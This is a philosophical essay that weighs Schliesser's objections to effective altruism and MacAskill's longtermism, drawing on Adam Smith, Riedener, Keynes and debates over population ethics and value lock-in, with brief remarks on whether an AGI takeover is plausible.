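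### Eighty trillion against eight billion

Suppose the critic wins the argument so far. Counting each future person's claim at a hundredth of a living person's would still leave the future far ahead, so let the spectator agree to a thousandth. MacAskill's figure is 80 trillion future people, which assumes that humanity lasts another million years at its present size, with about 8 billion people in each century. Then:

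- future people: 80 trillion × 1/1,000 = the equivalent of 80 billion present claims
- living people: 8 billion × 1 = 8 billion present claims

The future still outweighs the present by ten to one. The critic would have to count each future person one ten-thousandth as much as a present person to make the two equal.

The result depends on how long we expect humanity to last, and longtermists have drawn different figures from the lifespan of a typical mammalian species. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the time remaining at over 200,000 years. With the same population, that gives about 16 trillion future people, and the ratio falls to two to one. MacAskill gave a low estimate of about 1,000 future people for each person now alive in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism. At that figure, the two sides are equal.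 But he also thinks humanity might last far longer than a typical mammal, and if there is any real chance of that, future people outweigh present people again.

Donors cannot decide what to do from totals like these alone, because no donor can help all future people. Suppose one project will certainly save a thousand living people, and another has a small chance of preventing an extinction that would rule out all 80 trillion future lives. If we count each future life as a thousandth of a present one, and treat creating a life as being as good as saving one, the second project does more expected weighted good whenever its chance of success is better than one in 80 million. Both assumptions are open to dispute, the second especially. But a critic who accepts them has to say that the chance of success is smaller than that, or that we have no idea what it is.

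Riedener rejects discounting benefits merely because they come later, since time in itself doesn't seem to matter. If the universe froze tonight for a thousand years and then carried on without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason to buy your partner a birthday present. Even a tiny discount of this kind would settle the matter in our favour. He calculates that if a benefit lost just 0.01% of its value with each year of delay, our interests would count for more than 10⁴³ times those of people in a million years, which no plausible population could make up for.

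Riedener also doesn't think that special relationships can justify caring less about people in the far future. Kinship, gratitude and friendship give us reasons to care more about some people than about complete strangers, but no reason to care less about anyone than about a complete stranger, and we already owe strangers a good deal. The objection applies to Smith's order of care, which consists largely of such relationships. Smith's order can justify putting Helen's children ahead of both the flood victims and people in the far future, but it gives no reason to rank those future people below the flood victims.

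### Refusing to add up

A critic who accepts that we can help must therefore reject adding small claims together. Ben-Moshe (2021) defends Smith's spectator against the political philosopher John Rawls's charge that an impartial spectator simply maximises utility and ignores that people live separate lives. If the defence succeeds, a Smithian can at least consistently refuse to merge 80 trillion small claims into one enormous claim.

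Smith's text only partly supports this refusal. He does deny that France's larger population should determine what a British subject cares about. But he defends this by saying that mankind as a whole does better when people attend to their own countries, and mankind includes the French. If mankind did better when some people attended to the far future, the same reasoning would support their doing so.

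Riedener argues on different grounds that we have two reasons to care less about people in the far future than about living strangers. The first is authenticity. Their pleasures and achievements may be so unlike ours that we cannot appreciate them, and a person who works for goods she cannot appreciate is inauthentic, like a Zen teacher who privately finds meditation tedious. The second is meaning. Riedener compares a woman who raises a daughter with loving attention to the sperm donor who made the birth possible. Both helped to bring about a good life, but the daughter's life reflects the mother's values and efforts far more, and so adds more meaning to the mother's own. Our contribution to lives a million years away would be like the donor's, but even weaker.

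He sees that these reasons would achieve little if they only reduced the weight of each future claim, because the claims of a large enough future population would still outweigh ours. He therefore suggests that at some point, in some contexts, the claims of our contemporaries take priority however many future people are at stake, though he admits it is hard to say when. By "contemporaries" he means anyone living within the next couple of hundred years or so, which includes many people not yet born. He thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now, and objects only to the view that nearly all our decisions should depend on it.

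The argument from authenticity seems weakest when applied to suffering. We may not be able to imagine what will delight people in a million years, but if they can be in agony, we know something about why that is bad. De Grouchy's abstract idea of pain would be enough to move us, and Smith thought that if we vividly imagined the misery of any "innocent and sensible being", we would not be indifferent to it. Riedener himself concedes that if welfare were only pleasure, we could care about it authentically at any distance.

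### Needing people to come after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives reasons to care about the future that don't involve weighing populations. The John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox* describes his view that our projects and attachments draw much of their meaning from the belief that people will live after us. A cancer researcher who learned that humanity would die out shortly after her own death might well see less point in her research. Scheffler calls this continuing human life the "collective afterlife", and concludes that we depend on future people more than we realise. Smith described a similar dependence in people who gave up their lives for fame they would never enjoy. They imagined "those applauses which they were never to hear", and so relied on others being alive to applaud them.

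In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman points out that Scheffler concentrates on how people would react to learning that nobody will come after them, and Timmerman asks how they ought to react. The reconstructed Smithian argument has the same gap between what people feel and what they should feel. Even if Scheffler can justify the reaction he describes, his reasons support a different kind of concern for the future than MacAskill's do. The researcher needs successors who can use her results and live decently. It isn't obvious that she would have ten times as much reason to care about the future if she had 80 trillion successors instead of eight trillion.

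## What Schliesser objects to in effective altruism

Schliesser's objections to effective altruism mostly begin with a problem that remains even when donors are impartial. Someone who decides that flood victims in Bangladesh matter exactly as much as those in the next county may still not know what her hundred pounds will do there. In his April 2024 post on shallow ponds, Schliesser allows that the drowning child example may be a good guide to our immediate duties, but he thinks it is a bad guide to the relation between donors in rich countries and people in poor ones.

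### Four things the pond leaves out

Schliesser's post joined a debate between Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford who had attacked effective altruism in *Wired*, and Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol who had replied on his own blog. According to Schliesser, Pettigrew took Wenar to be arguing that the charities GiveWell recommends do some harm as well as good, and that nobody can be sure of the outcome beforehand. Pettigrew thought neither point was a good enough reason to stop giving. He argued that because most of the world's wealth is far from most of its poverty, donors who gave only locally would "entrench inequality and abandon those with the greatest need". He also complained that critics seldom offer a workable alternative.

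Schliesser accepts a good deal of this. He says that long causal chains, intermediaries who take a share, and unforeseen side effects are part of ordinary action. But he objects that Wenar and Pettigrew both treat the distance between donor and recipient as a matter of length, when there is also a border between them, with different institutions on each side. International and domestic rules help explain why one side has money to give and the other needs it.

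Second, Schliesser argues that individuals usually can't change such rules, so changing them takes collective political action. He finds it odd that effective altruists, who think of themselves as a world-historical movement, have put so little of their joint effort into politics. He wonders whether this is because they recruit people who benefit from existing arrangements. He prefers the nineteenth-century followers of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who campaigned for education, free trade, open borders and representative government.

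Third, the pond example leaves out history. It would be unseemly to ask how the child got into the water while she is drowning. But people may be poor today because of past oppression, and a method that considers only future effects ignores reparations. Schliesser's last objection concerns power. Bentham's followers knew that their theories themselves had power over what donors and governments aimed at. Schliesser calls it a "category error" to model our choices on examples of ponds and runaway trolleys that leave out politics.

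The third point changes the nature of the claim most. If Helen's country grew rich partly by taking wealth from Bengal, and if such debts pass to those who inherit the gains, some of what she calls giving is really repayment. In Smith's terms, that repayment would be a matter of justice, which a government may enforce, rather than beneficence. Schliesser doesn't put it this way. The argument would give some distant strangers a stronger claim than Singer's argument does, because Singer's applies to any well-off person who can help.

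The second point is more open to challenge. Fergus, a commenter, recalled that about a decade earlier the usual complaint was that effective altruists neglected causes such as climate policy, where political advocacy might achieve a lot. Effective altruists had since tried to evaluate such advocacy, in a 174-page report that Wenar dismissed as guesswork. Barrett and Schmidt argue that because institutions affect the long-term future, improving that future may be a political priority as well as a question for philanthropists. Effective altruism's principles therefore don't exclude politics, and the complaint must be about how the movement has spent its time.

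Political reform can also go wrong. Wenar had proposed that rich countries use their own trade laws to stop buying resources stolen from the people of poor countries. Chris Armstrong, who has published a critique of the proposal, objected in a comment on the post that research on economic sanctions shows how badly the poor can suffer when trade stops. Schliesser agreed that, judged by its consequences, Wenar's idea was "not very helpful". So reformers need the kind of evidence that effective altruists ask of charities. That evidence is harder to get for reforms because nobody can run a trial on a country's trade laws.

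### South Korea

Schliesser points to South Korea to show that there are alternatives to effective altruism. Half a century ago it was very poor, but it became rich within a generation, despite heavy military spending and, for part of that time, a corrupt and cruel dictator. He is fairly confident that charity from outsiders was not among the main causes. He says the same of the billions of people elsewhere who have left extreme poverty since.

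Richard Melvin replied in the comments that this confidence was misplaced, since Christianity would not be the most common religion in South Korea if foreign donors had not paid for missionaries. He didn't claim that missionaries caused the growth, only that Schliesser should have considered them. That is fair, but the example mostly holds.

A bigger difficulty is that although South Korea shows a country can escape poverty without much charity, it doesn't show that a donor can make this happen. Helen can buy mosquito nets for a hundred pounds, but not economic growth. If she found an organisation that reliably improved courts or trade rules, an effective altruist would tell her to compare it with the nets and fund whichever did more good. Schliesser suggests that better institutions may do more "in the aggregate and over time" than direct giving. He may well be right, but this is a claim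 about which method works best, and effective altruists disagree about that among themselves. Pettigrew's defence still holds for a child with malaria, who can't wait a generation for growth.

### Who asked the longtermists?

The series on *What We Owe the Future*, which ran from November 2022 to March 2023, is harsher. MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can still blow into many shapes but may soon set. He calls the setting "value lock-in", meaning that one set of values comes to govern the world for a very long time. He wants readers to help prevent it or, failing that, to make sure the values are open-minded.

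In the second post, Schliesser objects that MacAskill never explains what gives him and his "fellow self-elect" the authority to act as "philosophical legislators of much of the future". In the next, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) adds that most of MacAskill's own examples of lasting lock-in are the work of conquerors. He thinks someone who had noticed this should be warier of joining "team lock-in".

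Stein's review, *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, supplies part of an answer. Stein reads MacAskill as arguing that later generations will probably have better judgment than ours, so we should keep their options open rather than fix our values for them. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks MacAskill wants to lock in his own opinions. It is a less good reply to the objection about authority, because keeping options open is also a decision on everyone's behalf, including people who believe that their religion or way of life is right and ought to last. In the sixth post, Schliesser points out that wanting a "plurality of values" is different from tolerating people whose views are closed-minded or averse to moral risk.

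The objection is weaker when Schliesser makes it on behalf of people not yet born. They can't authorise anyone, and every generation makes decisions for them when it builds cities or burns coal. He himself wrote in February 2024 that democracies find it very difficult to take the needs of "non-existing voters" seriously, especially against powerful lobbies. If so, future people will have a voice only if somebody speaks for them without their consent.

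The objection has more force when made on behalf of living people, who can be consulted. But MacAskill mostly recommends persuasion, voting and political activism, which are ordinary ways of seeking authority in a democracy. The Quaker abolitionists he admires had no mandate either. His movement would be harder to defend if its influence came mainly from a few rich donors, and Schliesser suspected in 2024 that billionaires' economic interests had captured it intellectually.

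### The man of system

In Part VI of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith describes someone who legislates for others in this spirit. The "man of system" is so in love with his ideal plan of government that he can't bear the smallest departure from it. He imagines he can arrange people as easily as a hand arranges chess pieces, forgetting that in society every piece has "a principle of motion of its own". If he pushes people one way while they want to go another, the result is misery and disorder. Smith preferred a reformer like Solon, the Athenian lawgiver, who settled for the best laws his people could bear when he couldn't give them ideal ones.

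Smith's warning about the man of system resembles Schliesser's complaint, since both are about planners who ignore what other people want. But the man of system has a complete plan and insists on all of it at once, whatever the opposition, while MacAskill says we don't know enough to have such a plan. Smith granted that a statesman needs some general idea of perfect policy to guide him. He thought sovereign princes were by far the most dangerous political theorists, because they had the power to impose their ideas. His warning would apply much more to a government that forced longtermist policies on an unwilling public than to a philosopher who tries to persuade people with a book.

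Schliesser doesn't make this comparison or mention his own book on Smith in the second, third, fourth or sixth post, but the idea of "responsible speech" that he finds in Smith would suit his purpose. In the first post, he accepts that *What We Owe the Future* was meant to help build a movement, so readers shouldn't judge it by all the standards of a journal article. The test he attributes to Smith also requires an author who is recruiting people to consider what they will do if they believe him, so a movement-builder should be more careful about this than someone writing for a journal.

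In a January 2024 post on philosophy's place in the division of labour, Schliesser rejects the picture of the philosopher as a creative genius with mystical powers of understanding "the totality of things". He mentions Smith as a good defender of the view that philosophers should bring specialists' knowledge together. Schliesser doubts that view, partly because it makes room for the genius. Smith himself wasn't drawn to the idea of the philosopher as genius, though. He says in *The Wealth of Nations* that a philosopher differs from a street porter less by nature than by habit, custom and education.

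### Conscience and indignation

By March 2023 Schliesser was uneasy that longtermists didn't understand why they provoked such hostility and kept replying that their critics had misunderstood them. In the sixth post, he begins his explanation of the hostility with the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's claim that the worst fate a person can suffer is being unable to avoid acting against conscience. Schliesser is willing to call this merely a very bad fate, and cites Smith's example of Calas, an innocent man convicted of murder, who was wretched even though he had done nothing against his conscience.

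Schliesser needs only the weaker claim that being implicated in ends we find repugnant is very bad and makes us indignant. He thinks longtermists are likely to cause this indignation. For example, MacAskill is willing to consider human enhancement, to which many people have conscientious objections. People also resent being overlooked, and in MacAskill's overall view the needs of everyone now alive are "a drop in the bucket". As far as Schliesser can recall, MacAskill never uses the word "conscience", which surprises him because the hero of MacAskill's book, the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay, appealed to it. Schliesser predicts political resistance, and worse.

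This is a sensible warning about politics, but it doesn't show that longtermists are wrong. Lay, for example, was right even though he made slave-owners indignant. A commenter called MisterMr went further and described conscience as the expectations we have absorbed from other people. In his view, utilitarians are trying to work out what conscience *ought* to tell us, so they can't start from what it tells us now.

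Smith would have partly agreed with this, since his judge within also starts from other people's opinions but can overrule them. Schliesser shows only that many people would be indignant at what longtermists propose, while a critic who followed Smith would have to show that an impartial spectator who knew the proposals and the reasons for them would be indignant too.

### Keynes and the price of copper

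The previous section's arithmetic favoured a project to prevent extinction over one that saves a thousand lives if the first had a better than one in 80 million chance of success. Schliesser doubts that anybody could know whether it did. In the fourth post, *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that* (2023), he quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever". A gambler with a fair die knows the odds of a six, but Keynes thought that we have nothing from which to work out the odds of a war, which is different from thinking that the odds are low.

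Schliesser concedes that copper forecasts have improved, but thinks Keynes's outlook is sound. He observes that even Singer, asked about the collapse of FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, found it "very hard to reckon up the total balance sheet". If the effects of past events are so hard to add up, effects over the very long term must be much harder. MacAskill replies that uncertainty "cuts both ways", since a danger may arrive sooner than we expect. Schliesser complains that MacAskill treats this as permission to produce confident numbers.

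Economic growth is another example. MacAskill fears that technological progress will stall, and relies partly on models by the Stanford economist Chad Jones in which a shrinking population produces fewer new ideas. Schliesser quotes Jones's statement that his results "are not a forecast", and adds that small modelling errors grow over long periods. Suppose an economist estimates growth at 1% a year when it is really 1.1%. Her figure for total output will be about 10% too low after a century, but after ten thousand years the true figure will be about 20,000 times hers.

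This uncertainty is also a problem for critics, because someone who holds that nobody can estimate the chance of preventing extinction can't also say that the chance is too small to matter. Keynes wrote in the same article that practical people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had "a good Benthamite calculation" behind them. A health ministry, for example, must decide how much to spend on preparing for pandemics even without reliable odds. It can justify the spending by the benefit to people now alive, without an estimate for the year 3000. Keynes's point about uncertainty is a stronger objection to the claim that the far future should dominate our decisions, because that claim depends on multiplying enormous populations by tiny probabilities and trusting the answer.

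### Other people's children

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with actions affecting who is born, how many people there are and how well they live. MacAskill considers it crucial to longtermism. Schliesser thinks it encourages "an unhealthy interest in other people's reproductive choices", and that its history supports this view. In the seventeenth century William Petty made the management of populations more scientific "while terrorizing the Irish". Several founders of modern statistics were involved in eugenics.

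MacAskill argues for having more children, partly because they grow up to pay taxes, build infrastructure and think of new ideas, but he opposes restrictions on contraception and abortion. Schliesser replies that this position still leaves governments free to favour the parents whose children they expect to be the best taxpayers and inventors. He notes that some IVF policies already take account of parental "risk factors" for a child's welfare. His suspicion rests on what MacAskill hasn't ruled out, and he offers no evidence that MacAskill wants such policies.

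A commenter called engels asked whether environmental ethics then creates an unhealthy interest in what other people buy, or sexual ethics in who they sleep with. He argued that any of these subjects can attract busybodies, but that this doesn't discredit them. This seems right, and governments affect birth rates anyway through their spending on schools and childcare.

Another commenter, John Q, suggested that many of the problems would go away if governments aimed for the highest average welfare instead of the highest total. What is best for a family would then have no general reason to conflict with what is best for society. If the goal is the highest total, a couple who stop at two children when a third would have been happy have made the world worse than it could have been, even if nobody alive is worse off. Someone who believes this has a reason to care about the couple's decision, though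 not necessarily a right to interfere in it.

### Lock-in without world peace

MacAskill thinks our age resembles China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in which rival philosophies competed before the culture became fixed. Schliesser, who teaches the period, points out that it is also called the Warring States. He suspects that ideas stayed diverse partly because no empire was strong enough to suppress them. If so, anyone who fears lock-in should study the institutions that prevent empires, whereas MacAskill mostly studies technology. Schliesser also doubts that technology by its nature makes values more uniform. Writing preserved some ideas for thousands of years, but it also helped people produce many more.

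MacAskill worries most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any intellectual work people can. He cites a paper that argues an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser concludes that the whole argument depends on world peace, which he considers utopian while climate change is worsening.

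This objection fails. The sentence Schliesser quotes describes one way lock-in could happen, and there may be others. A single state that used AGI to defeat its rivals wouldn't need their agreement, and most of MacAskill's historical examples came about through conquest. In a passage Schliesser quotes in the sixth post, MacAskill worries about a race in which the contestants "resort to military force". If Schliesser is right that empires are bad for the diversity of ideas, MacAskill has another reason to fear this outcome.

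In 2023 Schliesser was also sceptical about AGI itself. In January, he gave as an example of MacAskill's overconfidence the claim that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AGI within fifty years below 10%. A month later, *The Great Endarkenment and the Cognitive Division of Labor, Part I* (2023) discussed the philosopher Elijah Millgram's argument that specialists can no longer understand or assess one another's work. If Millgram is right, Schliesser wrote, people who fear a takeover by AGI "have it backwards", because society is more likely to fall apart by itself, and AGIs would have as much trouble coordinating as we do. In the middle of the year, he called extinction caused by AGI "a lot more far-fetched" than the philosopher Daniel Dennett's fear that counterfeit people online would destroy civilisation.

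AI has advanced quickly since Schliesser wrote these remarks, and MacAskill's 10% estimate now looks cautious. This progress doesn't affect Schliesser's doubts about the very long term, because it doesn't make the year 3000 any easier to predict.
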